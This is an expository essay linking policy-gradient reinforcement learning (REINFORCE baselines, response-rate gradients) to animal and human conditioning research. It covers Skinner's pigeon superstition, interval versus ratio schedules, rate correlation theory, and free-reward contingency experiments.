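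The proof depends on how quickly a program stops trying alternatives when it keeps choosing the same action. Without a baseline, each choice raises the preference for that action by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of trying anything else falls exponentially. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the program may never try another action. With V as the baseline, the updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, because V approaches the reward of the favoured action. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the program is guaranteed to try another action eventually. A difference in variance cannot explain the result, because the variance of the updates grows without bound as the policy becomes certain, with or without the baseline.

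The theorem requires the exact value of V, but a real learner would have only an estimate. It also assumes rewards are bounded and one action is strictly best. If the rewards are noisy, the step size must shrink according to a formula that includes the true mean reward of the chosen action, which a real learner would not have either.

Convergence can also take a very long time. In one simulation in the same paper, a program chose among 20 actions. The best two had average rewards of about 0.97 and 0.95, but the rewards were very noisy, and the best action gave either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability. The program initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time, and took about eight million updates to move away from it.

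### Superstition in pigeons

The program that came to press 78% of the time, even though its food was free, resembles the pigeons in Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), which also received food whatever they did. Skinner reported that six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

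Skinner also followed one bird that had developed a sideways hop while receiving food once a minute. After the food stopped, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it had nearly stopped hopping. It began again when the food returned. Skinner then withheld the food until the hopping died out a second time. When the food came back, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping.

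This is much like running the program twice from the same starting point and getting a different preference each time. The match is closer if the program has a small positive baseline. Skinner argued that responses weaken when no food follows them, and that long gaps between feedings are less effective because they contain more unrewarded responses. With a positive baseline, a bin without food likewise weakens the action just taken, whereas with no baseline it changes nothing.

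Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with closer observation. Four pigeons received free food either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer recorded what they did each second. Soon after eating, the birds did different things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. But just before the food came, when accidental strengthening should have been most effective, all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening.

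Accidental strengthening also has difficulty explaining how this pecking developed. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than doing anything else, and food most often followed this behaviour. If food simply strengthened whatever came before it, the birds should have kept doing this, but they abruptly stopped and began to peck. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so there had been no pecking for food to strengthen.

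Staddon and Simmelhag thought that the time since the last feeding had come to signal food, and that pigeons peck in anticipation because food makes them peck. They did not think this could explain every case. One of their own birds regularly kept its head in the opening before food until they changed the schedule.

Later evidence also mostly goes against Skinner's explanation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Laboratory and Applied Research on Response-Independent Schedules*, review nine pigeon experiments that Timberlake and Lucas published in 1985. Nearly all of the pigeons turned away from the feeder after eating and came back before the next delivery, when they stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall. They tended to behave similarly even when the experimenters withheld food from any bird that was near the feeder in the last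 three seconds before a delivery. In a 1987 study by Ono, only three of 20 students developed consistent superstitious behaviour when rewards arrived regardless of how they moved three levers.

Skinner stood by his original observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he said that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that a hungry pigeon would soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography".

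A program without a baseline therefore models Skinner's explanation well but the pigeons' behaviour poorly. The program can come to favour any action, depending on chance. The birds that Staddon and Simmelhag observed converged on a response typical of feeding pigeons, and dropped another response even though food had followed it far more often.

### Rules that need an accurate baseline

REINFORCE has the same average update with or without a baseline because its score averages zero. Some proposed rules for learning in the brain lack this property, so an inaccurate baseline changes their average update as well as the spread of individual updates.

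Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, studied rules for changing synapses, the connections through which neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. In these rules, recent activity in the two connected neurons leaves a short-lived trace at the synapse, and a reward signal that reaches all synapses then turns the trace into a lasting change. The average change is the covariance of the signal and the trace, plus the product of their averages. This is the earlier decomposition, with the trace as e and the reward minus its baseline as the signal.

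They compared two rules, R-max and R-STDP. R-max uses the difference between the receiving neuron's actual spikes and the number expected at that moment, so its trace averages zero, just as y − p does. R-STDP uses the order of the spikes. When the reward signal is positive, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. The R-STDP trace generally does not average zero.

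Frémaux and colleagues trained five simulated neurons to fire at particular times in response to a one-second pattern of input, with more reward the closer the spikes came to those times. The reward signal was the reward minus its recent average, plus a constant error that they varied. An error of about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation was enough to stop R-STDP from learning the pattern. With a negative error of more than about 0.4 standard deviations, the neurons did worse after training than before.

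R-max tolerated errors of this size much better, and taking smaller steps over 80,000 trials instead of 5,000 made up for most of the damage. This did not help R-STDP, because its average update was wrong, and more trials cannot correct that. The neurons' mistakes fit this explanation. They fired too early when the error was positive, as they also do when the spike-timing rule operates without any reward, and too late when the error was negative.

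A single baseline is not enough for R-STDP to learn several patterns. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 on one of two equally common patterns and 0.4 on the other. The overall average of 0.6 is then 0.2 too low for the first and 0.2 too high for the second. Frémaux and colleagues found that R-STDP with a single average performed worse than an untrained network when there was more than one pattern. With a separate running average for each pattern, R-STDP could learn at least 32 patterns at once.

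The damage is not always so severe. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied a network that chooses between two options by comparing the signals from two groups of neurons. After each choice, the connection strength for each option changes by the step size times

(R − fE[R]) × (N − gE[N])

where N is the activity of that option's neurons, and f and g are the fractions of the mean reward and mean activity that the synapse manages to subtract. (The letters f and g replace Loewenstein's α and β, since α is already the step size here.) The average of this product is

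Cov(R, N) + (1 − f)(1 − g)E[R]E[N]

If either fraction is 1, the second term disappears. If both are 0.9, the term is 1% of E[R]E[N], so two approximate corrections can together be quite accurate.

If the reward does not depend on the choice, the covariance is zero, but any uncorrected part of the second term makes both connections grow as long as rewards continue. In a simulation where the synapse subtracted 90% of the mean activity and none of the mean reward, the connection strength rose steadily. Because real synapses cannot grow indefinitely, Loewenstein then added a decay term, and the strength settled at a value far from the one the exact rule produces.

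The network's choices changed much less than its connections. The second term affects both options equally, and the choice depends on their relative strength, so small errors in subtraction moved the choices only slightly towards an even split. Animals show a similar deviation from the matching law, which describes how they divide their choices between two sources of reward.

Loewenstein attributed this tolerance to the many combinations of connection strengths that produce the same choices. Errors should matter more in a task with few solutions, which may be why small ones did so much harm when neurons had to fire at precise times. Even in the two-option task, if the network had a built-in bias towards one option, the inexact rule only partly corrected it, whereas the exact covariance rule adjusted the connections until the bias no longer affected the choices.

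## Response rates and reward rates

The bins that psychologists use to measure ΔP show whether an animal responded, but not how fast. A rat can press a lever ten times a minute or a hundred, and what it gains by pressing faster depends on the reward schedule. A policy-gradient program that sets its own response rate learns from an estimate of this gain, which is the slope of reward rate against response rate. The leading psychological theory uses a correlation instead. The slope and the correlation often agree, but they differ when rewards change in size, when free rewards arrive, or when something else influences both responding and reward.

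### Feedback functions

Psychologists call the relation between response rate and reward rate on a schedule its feedback function. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line. If each response has probability n of earning a reward, an animal that makes B responses a minute earns Y = nB rewards a minute. For an interval schedule, Perez and Dickinson give a widely used formula:

Y = B / (tB + a)

Here t is the average interval and a depends on how the animal spaces its responses. According to Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, a equals 1 if the responses come at roughly random moments, and is larger if they come in bouts.

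Suppose the interval averages half a minute, a is 1, and a rat presses 60 times a minute. It earns 60/31, or about 1.94 rewards a minute, which is 1/31 or 0.032 rewards per press. The slope of the function at that point is

dY/dB = a / (tB + a)² = 1/31² ≈ 0.001

so pressing once more each minute would earn only about a thousandth of a reward more. A ratio schedule that pays for one press in 31 gives the same 1.94 rewards at the same speed, but its slope is 0.032, which is 31 times as steep. The rat could not tell the two schedules apart by how often a press pays.

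In real rats, reward rate varies with response rate as expected. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compares rats' pressing for cocaine before and during punishment, which slowed their pressing. On a ratio schedule averaging 20 presses, rewards fell along with pressing, and the correlation between the two was 0.89. On an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds, rewards fell less than pressing did, and a curve that levels off fitted the data much better than a straight line.

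### Rate correlation theory

In *The Correlation-Based Law of Effect* (1973), William Baum proposed that behaviour depends on the correlation between responses and rewards over time, rather than on contiguity. As Perez and Dickinson describe the method, Baum divided a session into successive samples and plotted the number of rewards in each against the number of responses. Dickinson later argued that the correlation an animal experiences determines how well it learns that its action produces the outcome.

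Perez and Dickinson turned this idea into a working model. Their simulated rat remembers the last 20 samples, each 20 seconds long, so its memory covers 400 seconds. Every 20 seconds the newest sample replaces the oldest, and the rat computes Pearson's correlation coefficient from the 20 pairs of counts:

correlation = Cov(b, r) / (s_b × s_r)

where b is the number of responses in a sample, r is the number of rewards, and s_b and s_r are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and zero if there is no linear relation. The strength of goal-directed control, g, is then a weighted average of the newest correlation and the mean of the earlier ones. In the main simulations each had a weight of one half.

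The correlation cannot fully explain responding, for two reasons that Perez and Dickinson acknowledge. Animals respond steadily on interval schedules, where the correlation is low. They also stop responding when the food stops, but the correlation cannot be computed from a memory that contains no rewards, so g would stay at its last value.

The model therefore includes a habit system that works by contiguity. Its strength, h, rises after a rewarded response in proportion to 1 − (g + h) and falls after an unrewarded one in proportion to g + h. The probability of responding in each second is an S-shaped function of g + h. Devaluing the outcome removes g from the sum but leaves h unchanged. If food stops completely, h falls below zero until it cancels g. This fits a 1993 experiment by Rescorla, in which rats stopped responding when food stopped but still showed a normal effect of devaluation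 after retraining with a different reward.

### The policy gradient for a response rate

Now let a program control its own response rate. Suppose it responds at random moments, λ times a minute on average. The number of responses in a minute, N, then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N) = λ^N e^(−λ) / N!

The score with respect to λ is

N/λ − 1 = (N − λ)/λ

With λ at 60, a minute with 66 responses has a score of 0.1 and a minute with 54 has a score of −0.1. Multiplying the score by R, the reward collected in that minute, and averaging over many minutes gives the derivative of expected reward:

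E[R(N − λ)] / λ = Cov(N, R) / λ

Another kind of program might draw a target rate x for each minute from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The distribution's score with respect to μ is (x − μ)/σ², so the derivative of expected reward with respect to μ is Cov(x, R)/σ².

These are the same quantity because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. In both cases the program divides the covariance of rewards and responses by the variance of its responses, which gives the slope of a regression of rewards on responses. That slope was ΔP for a single yes-or-no choice, and here it is the extra reward per extra response.

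Small changes in λ and μ show why this should match the slope of the feedback function. Raising λ from 60 to 60.1 adds one response, on average, to one minute in ten, so the derivative with respect to λ is the average gain from one more response. Raising μ shifts every rate the normal program samples by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to μ is the average slope of the reward curve over those rates.

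On an interval schedule, an extra press often collects a reward that the next press would have collected anyway. If the next press falls in the next minute, the program counts the reward as a gain for this minute and leaves out the later loss. In the example with t = 0.5 and 60 presses a minute, pressing once more a minute produces a lasting gain of about 0.001 rewards a minute, plus about 0.0005 rewards that would otherwise have been collected after the window. This second amount stays almost the same for any window longer than a few seconds, so it matters less the longer the window is. The table assumes random responding and an interval schedule in which food becomes available at random and waits for the next press.

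| Length of window | Slope on the interval schedule | Slope on the ratio schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.0307 | 0.0323 |
| 1 second | 0.0205 | 0.0323 |
| 20 seconds | 0.0026 | 0.0323 |
| 1 minute | 0.0015 | 0.0323 |
| 10 minutes | 0.0011 | 0.0323 |

In a very short window, the slope is the reward per press, which is similar for the two schedules. Over ten minutes, the slope is close to that of the feedback function. For a policy gradient, contiguity and rate correlation, usually treated as rival explanations, correspond to short and long windows for adding up rewards. With Perez and Dickinson's 20-second samples, the slope for the ratio schedule is about 13 times the slope for the interval schedule, rather than 31 times.

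### What Pearson's formula discards

The slope is the covariance of responses and rewards divided by the variance of responses. The correlation is the same covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it has no units. For random responding on a ratio schedule, the covariance per minute is nλ, the variance of responses is λ and the variance of rewards is nλ. The slope is therefore n and the correlation is the square root of n.

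| Ratio schedule | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| One response in ten earns one pellet | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| One response in ten earns three pellets | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| One response in forty earns one pellet | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| One in ten earns one pellet, and equally many free pellets arrive at random | 0.22 | 0.1 |

Tripling the size of the reward triples the slope but does not affect the correlation. A learner that used only the correlation would have to get the reward's value from somewhere else. Perez and Dickinson supply it by multiplying g by the outcome's current value, which is also how their model accounts for devaluation.

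Free pellets that arrive independently of responses leave the slope unchanged, because pressing still earns what it did before. But they make the reward count more variable, which lowers the correlation. A rat that followed the correlation would press less, while a policy-gradient program would, on average, go on as before with noisier updates. If the free pellets come only when the animal has not pressed, the slope falls too, because the animal gives up a chance of a free pellet each time it presses.

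The correlation also depends on how much the animal varies its response rate. If responding becomes very regular, s_b shrinks and so does the correlation, even though the schedule has not changed. Perez and Dickinson use this to explain why long training produces habits. The average policy gradient does not shrink in this way, but individual estimates of it become very noisy when a program hardly varies its rate.

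### Effort and the rate that results

Both schedules have a positive slope, so without a penalty for responding, a policy-gradient program would speed up on both, though more slowly on the interval schedule. It would settle at different rates only if responding carried a penalty.

Suppose the effort of each press offsets 0.01 of a pellet's value. The program now speeds up when the slope is above 0.01 and slows down when it is below. On the half-minute interval schedule, the slope equals 0.01 when (0.5B + 1)² = 100, which is 18 presses a minute. On the ratio schedule that rewards one press in 31, the slope is 0.032 at every speed, so the program accelerates until it can go no faster. Perez and Dickinson credit Niv and colleagues with an economic argument of this kind, in which the animal responds faster until the extra reward is no longer worth the extra effort.

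Baum objects that such accounts specify the best rate but not how an animal reaches it. The policy gradient is at least one way to reach it, and it also reproduces a difference that Baum thinks earlier theories missed. Pigeons on ratio schedules stop pecking if the ratio is too high. In the data Baum presents, this happened below about 0.4 food deliveries a minute. On interval schedules they keep pecking however rare the food is. In the example, a ratio schedule that demands more than 100 presses per pellet has a slope below the cost at every speed, so the program slows down until it stops. On an interval schedule, a program that had nearly stopped would find food waiting almost every time it pressed. The slope there is close to 1 however long the interval, so some pressing is always worthwhile.

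The quantitative predictions fit less well. With a constant cost, doubling the interval should halve the response rate, but in two of the pigeon experiments that Baum describes, peck rates changed relatively little across the leaner interval schedules.

Baum's own model is closer to the policy gradient than the 1973 theory was in one respect, because its "Law of Covariance" refers to the slope of the feedback function, not to a correlation. But in this model the slope determines how much the food rate changes when the bird pecks faster or slower. The food rate then directly induces more or less pecking, in competition with the bird's other activities, so nothing in the model strengthens pecking in proportion to the slope.

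Baum also raises a problem with comparing response counts. Pigeons on interval schedules peck the key with a full movement of the head, but on ratio schedules they tend to flick, swipe or nibble at it, which operates the switch more often in the same time. Fitting the model to both kinds of schedule required a maximum of 200 switch operations per unit of time for ratio schedules and 100 for interval schedules. A bird with twice the response rate may therefore be spending no more of its time on the key.

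### Matching the rewards

An experiment can test whether animals are sensitive to the slope by holding everything else equal. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams did this in 1983 by yoking, which means using one animal's results to set another's schedule. According to Perez and Dickinson, one group of rats worked on an interval schedule, and each rat in a second group worked on a ratio schedule with the same probability of reward per press as its partner in the first. After the experimenters devalued the food, the ratio group pressed less and the interval group did not.

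Another pair of groups was matched on rewards per minute instead. The interval rats pressed more slowly, so a larger share of their presses earned a reward, and a theory based on reward probability would predict that they learned more about what pressing does. Again, only the ratio rats responded to devaluation. In the model's simulation of the matched-probability experiment, g reached about 0.4 by the third session on the ratio schedule and stayed near zero on the interval schedule.

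People show a similar difference. In a 2001 study by Reed, participants pressed a space bar to make investments in a fictional task. They pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with the same reward probability. They also judged pressing to be more effective at producing the outcome on ratio schedules, whether the schedules had equal reward probabilities or equal reward rates.

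Pérez (2020), in *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate*, matched reward probability and reward rate within the same participants and again found more responding on the ratio schedules. Performance did not differ between two types of interval schedule that had equivalent correlations but different reward probabilities, although it should have if reward probability had been driving their responding.

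### Pauses between responses

An older explanation of these results does not rely on correlation. On an interval schedule, waiting makes the next response more likely to be rewarded, so rewards tend to follow long pauses. If reward strengthens the pause that came before it, the animal slows down. On a ratio schedule, the length of the pause does not affect the chance of reward.

Here are the figures for an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds:

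| Pause before each response | Chance that the response pays | Rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3% | 1.97 |
| 10 seconds | 28% | 1.70 |
| 60 seconds | 86% | 0.86 |

Waiting for a minute makes the next response much more likely to earn a reward but more than halves the animal's reward rate. A policy-gradient program that chose the length of each pause and learned only from whether the next response earned a reward would come to wait longer and longer. If it learned from reward per minute instead, it would speed up, as long as responding carried no penalty. So a policy gradient is compatible with the explanation from pauses too, and the outcome depends on what the program treats as its action and the period over which it counts reward.

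Baum rejects the explanation because it predicts extremely low rates on interval schedules, which animals do not show, and fails to explain the very high rates on ratio schedules. Later versions are less extreme. In a 1984 model by Peele and colleagues, the animal remembers the pauses that preceded rewards and draws its next pause from among them, which reproduces the usual difference between the schedules. In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) calls the approach based on single responses and the approach based on extended activities different paradigms, and says that no experiment can decide between them. Particular theories within them can still be tested, and one schedule was designed to do this.

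Kuch and Platt introduced it in 1976 as the regulated-probability interval schedule. It sets the probability of reward for the next response in advance, from the animal's recent pace, so that waiting longer before that response does not help. The formula is

probability = (time taken by the last m responses) / (T × m)

where T is the average interval the experimenter wants between rewards. With T at 30 seconds and m at 5, someone who made the last five responses in 5 seconds has a 1 in 30 chance on the next one. At one response a second, that is a reward about every 30 seconds. If they slow to one response every 2 seconds, the chance rises to 1 in 15, and rewards still come about every 30 seconds. The feedback function is flat, as on an ordinary interval schedule at high rates, but the schedule does not reward any individual long pause.

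*Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies* (Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues, 2016) compared this schedule with a ratio schedule in Cambridge undergraduates, who pressed a space bar to put coins into dispensers of M&M sweets. The analysis excluded 9 of the 45 people tested, mostly because they had either not responded on a schedule that was needed to set the next one or had responded so fast that the resulting reward probability was too low to be useful. During training, the participants pressed about 50 times a minute on every schedule. They then had three minutes to divide their coins between a ratio dispenser and a regulated one, and they put more into the ratio dispenser (p = 0.02), although the reward probability had been 0.08 on both in training.

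This is evidence, though not very strong, that something other than reward probability and long pauses matters. The confidence interval for the effect size ran from almost zero to fairly large, and the difference appeared only when people could choose. Perez and colleagues suspect that pressing took too little effort during training to limit how much people pressed. That would fit the idea that a difference in slope changes the response rate only when responding takes effort.

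Experiments on rats have given mixed results. In 1990 Dawson and Dickinson found that rats responded fastest on a ratio schedule, slower on a regulated schedule and slowest on an ordinary interval schedule. If that is right, both explanations are partly correct, since removing the reward for long pauses closed only part of the gap. Two later studies found no lasting difference between ratio and regulated schedules, though rats still responded more slowly on ordinary interval schedules. Perez and Dickinson's model predicts this later result, because habit eventually takes over on both schedules and habit strength depends on reward probability. They treat Dawson and Dickinson's result as an anomaly.

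Delays are another reason to take contiguity seriously. Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, had 290 people make imaginary investments in two companies, with feedback either immediately or after five seconds. A fixed delay doesn't change the feedback function, since responding twice as fast on a ratio schedule still brings twice the reward. But people responded more slowly with the delay in all three experiments. When they then learned that one company's shares had crashed and the other's had improved, they adjusted their investments only where feedback had been immediate. That interaction was significant in the combined data (p = 0.018), but not in the planned analysis of any single experiment.

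Perez and Urcelay point out that rate correlation theory also predicts this, because delayed rewards can fall into a later sample than the responses that produced them. But the predicted effect is rather small for a delay this short. With 20-second samples, a five-second delay moves a quarter of the rewards into the next sample, so on a ratio schedule the covariance would fall by a quarter.

### Does the correlation decide what becomes a habit?

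Rate correlation theory also claims that the correlation determines whether behaviour is goal-directed. The best evidence comes from a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson. One group of rats had two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule. Another group had one lever on the same kind of schedule and received the second food regardless of whether they pressed. After 20 sessions, devaluation affected pressing in the two-lever group but not in the one-lever group.

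Both groups' schedules rewarded long pauses, so pauses cannot explain the difference between the groups. According to Perez and Dickinson, the rats with two levers switched between them about every ten seconds. For each lever, some samples in a rat's memory would have contained many presses and a lot of that lever's food, and others few presses and little of its food, which keeps the correlation between presses and food high.

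Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, tested the claim more directly. They gave groups of rats interval schedules that differed in how strongly response rate and reward rate were correlated. In their first experiment, the rats were sensitive to devaluation whether the correlation was strong or weak. In the second, where rewards were sparser, the rats were insensitive in both cases. In a third experiment, they confirmed that reward density mattered and found that extensive training on these schedules led to goal-directed action, whereas the theory would predict habit.

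The effect of reward density is uncertain. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats worked on a rich and a lean interval schedule within the same procedure, and devaluation seemed to reduce their responding less on the rich schedule. With some 470 rewards, these rats may have had enough experience to learn about the lean schedule, and alternating between schedules with different outcomes may also have kept their behaviour goal-directed.

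The last experiment by Garr and colleagues is more favourable to the theory. Goal-directed responding was stronger and appeared sooner when the interval was fixed than when it was random. On a fixed interval, animals respond little just after a reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so samples with more responses also tend to contain more rewards. Perez and Dickinson give this explanation for a similar result in an earlier study. Garr and colleagues also consider the possibility that the animal's certainty about when food will come is what matters.

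Much of the fixed-interval correlation exists because the passage of time affects both responding and reward, not because faster responding earns more. Pearson's formula compares every sample with a single average, so it includes the rise and fall over the interval in the contingency. A policy gradient would remove this pattern if the program's response rate depends on the time since the last reward, because the score then compares each response count with the program's normal rate at that moment. The slope that remains is small.

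The same confusion could explain why rats in an experiment that Bouton reviews stayed goal-directed for so long. A tone signalled when an interval schedule was in force, and the rats pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most ten times a minute otherwise. After as many as 66 sessions, devaluing the food still reduced their pressing. Since the rats pressed more during the tone and received all their food then, samples taken across the session would show a strong correlation between pressing and food, even if pressing faster during the tone produced almost no extra food.

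## Free rewards given to animals and people

Rats and people both press less when free rewards come so often that pressing no longer raises the chance of a reward, as expected if they track contingency. But free rewards also take time to eat, reduce appetite and change what an animal expects from its surroundings, and these effects could also reduce pressing. Frequent rewards can also make people feel that they control events they do not affect.

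### Hammond's rats

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. The program divided each session into unmarked one-second bins, as Vaghi and colleagues later did with people. It delivered water with one probability in bins with a press and another in bins without one. Hammond could therefore add free water without changing how often a press produced water, however fast the rat pressed.

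Every rat began on a high positive contingency. In Hammond's first experiment, as described in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency* (Scott, 1982), the probability of water was 0.05 in a second with a press and zero in a second without one. Hammond then raised the probability without a press to 0.05 as well. A rat that pressed in half the seconds would have received about 1.5 rewards a minute before the change and 3 a minute after it. All the rats pressed much less after the change, though they did not stop. Each press was still as likely to bring water as before, so the decline was not caused by presses no longer producing water.

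The second experiment compared four groups:

| Probability of water with and without a press, before | After | ΔP after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | Pressing fell |
| 0.05 and 0 | 0 and 0.05 | −0.05 | Pressing fell much further |
| 0.12 and 0 | 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.04 | Smallest fall of the two 0.12 groups |
| 0.12 and 0 | Equal | 0 | Larger fall than at 0.04, with much overlap between rats |

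A policy-gradient program would match part of this. At zero contingency its average update is zero, so it slows down only if pressing takes effort. Suppose the effort of each press is equivalent to losing 0.01 of a reward. The net gain from pressing is then −0.01 at zero contingency and −0.06 at the negative contingency, so at any given rate of pressing, the average update towards stopping is six times as large at the negative contingency. But when ΔP is 0.04, the net gain is still 0.03, and the program would keep pressing as much as it could. For it to slow down at an intermediate contingency, as the rats did, the effort per press has to rise with speed, so that the best rate falls as ΔP falls.

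Some rats with brain damage behave more like a program that has no penalty for effort. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, intact rats pressed less both when pressing made no difference to food and when it prevented food. Rats with lesions in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, pressed less only when pressing prevented food. The lesions may have done something quite different from removing a sense of effort, but the result shows that an animal can adjust to a negative contingency and fail to adjust to a zero one.

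There is also direct evidence that the frequency of an outcome can affect behavior when contingency does not change. Scott describes a 1975 experiment by Neffinger and Gibbon in which rats first learned to press a lever to avoid electric shocks. Shocks then came on none, half or all of the trials, whatever the rats did, so contingency was zero in all three conditions. Six of the 12 rats stopped pressing in all three. The other six kept pressing as long as there were any shocks, and pressed more when shocks were more frequent. Scott treats this as a drawback of using shocks to study contingency, at least in rats.

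Hammond's method has two weaknesses. A rat that pressed in every second would never receive the free water, so the experimenter cannot guarantee that an animal experiences the programmed contingency. Hammond also questioned whether a rat that pauses for five seconds makes five separate choices not to press.

Scott avoided both problems by studying which direction rats pushed a joystick instead of whether they pushed it. On some trials, only pushes close to a target direction earned food. On the others, food came regardless of direction. Scott adjusted the definition of "close" based on each rat's recent pushes, so the proportion of successful pushes stayed the same as the rat improved. Pushes clustered more closely around the target when direction mattered on a larger share of trials. Scott measured contingency by φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In all three experiments,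 the rats' final accuracy rose with φ in an orderly way.

### Time spent eating

Perez and Dickinson point out that a rat with more rewards spends more time handling and consuming them, and can't press while it does so. Pressing might therefore fall even if the rat had learned nothing about contingency. As a rough estimate, if a rat in Hammond's first experiment took five seconds over each reward, an increase from 1.5 to 3 rewards a minute would use up another 7.5 seconds of each minute, or an eighth of its time. That could explain some of the fall in pressing, but could hardly explain a large fall. Free food can also prompt other activity. Lansade, Marchand and colleagues (2017), in *Personality and predisposition to form habit behaviours during instrumental conditioning in horses*, give the example of a horse that begins to explore the table where the food appears instead of touching the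 object it was trained to touch.

The usual control is free food of a different kind, which takes just as long to eat but which the action does not produce. Perez and Dickinson report that rats press more in this condition than when the free and earned foods are the same. A study of marmosets suggests that both kinds of effect are real. In *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, Jackson, Horst and colleagues (2016) rewarded touches on a screen with one juice and also gave free juice, either the same kind or a different one. Responding declined over the sessions in both cases, but in monkeys without brain lesions it declined faster when the free juice matched the earned one. The slower decline with the different juice could come from drinking time, fuller stomachs, or touches now adding less to the monkeys' total supply of juice.

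### Pressing and judging in people

People who play for money don't have to eat or collect their rewards. In the space-bar task of Vaghi and colleagues, each 25-pence reward went straight onto a running total, and the message announcing it lasted half a second. After every two-minute block, participants rated the effect of pressing on a scale from −100 (pressing always prevented reward) to 100 (pressing always caused it). The table gives averages for the 27 healthy participants in the nine blocks whose order varied between participants.

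| P(O\|A) | P(O\|¬A) | ΔP | Presses per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | −15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.29 | −13 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.26 | −50 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.20 | −55 |

Contingency explains most of the differences in both columns, but not all. In the three blocks where ΔP was zero, ratings rose by 25 points (about 0.7 of the standard deviation between people) as reward became more frequent. Pressing fell by about 0.4 of a standard deviation over the same blocks. If people pressed because they felt in control, pressing should have risen with the ratings.

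Vaghi and colleagues also tested 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often repeat actions they consider excessive. The patients' ratings followed contingency about as well as those of the healthy participants. But the patients pressed more than the healthy participants when ΔP was 0.3 (p = 0.017), and possibly when it was zero (p = 0.08). Vaghi and colleagues conclude that the patients knew how much their actions mattered but used this knowledge less.

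I find one part of this conclusion less secure than the dissociation itself.

Pressing cost nothing in this task, so pressing in every second earned the most money whenever ΔP was positive. With a ΔP of 0.3, the patients' extra presses brought them closer to that rate, though both groups pressed less than a reward-maximising program would have.

In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues (2018) found that free rewards affected both the causal ratings and the choices of people with schizophrenia differently from those of healthy adults. Participants pressed buttons to tilt a vending machine left or right for two different snacks, each with probability 0.2 per second. One of the snacks also dropped with probability 0.2 in any second without a tilt, which reduced ΔP to zero for that snack's button but left it at 0.2 for the other. The 25 healthy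 adults pressed the button with the higher ΔP more often (d = 0.83, where d is a difference in standard deviations). The 25 people with schizophrenia showed no clear preference, and they rated the button with zero ΔP as more causal than the healthy group did (d = 1.06). Yet in an earlier stage without free snacks, they had been just as good as the healthy group at choosing a button that gave a reward with probability 0.2 over one that gave it with probability 0.05.

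In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) gave the same people several laboratory tests of habit, including contingency degradation, and found no evidence that the tests measured the same thing. This is a reason for caution in treating a weak response to free rewards as a sign of habit, as researchers often do.

### Frequent outcomes and the feeling of control

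The rise in ratings at zero contingency is an example of the outcome-density effect. The best-known case comes from Alloy and Abramson (1979), *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button, and a green light then came on or stayed off. When the light came on in 75% of trials whatever they did, students who were not depressed greatly overestimated their control. They overestimated it much less when the light came on in 25% of trials. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, but a replication by Dev and colleagues (2022), *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, did not find this difference.

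One explanation is biased sampling. People who want an outcome tend to act at nearly every opportunity, so they learn little about what happens when they don't. In *Illusion of Control* (Matute, 1996), people heard noises that ended regardless of what they did. Those who simply tried to stop the noise responded almost every time and believed that they were controlling it. Those told to respond about half the time, to find out how much control they had, judged their control more accurately. *Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2011) likewise found that the more often people acted, the more control they felt over an outcome their actions did not affect.

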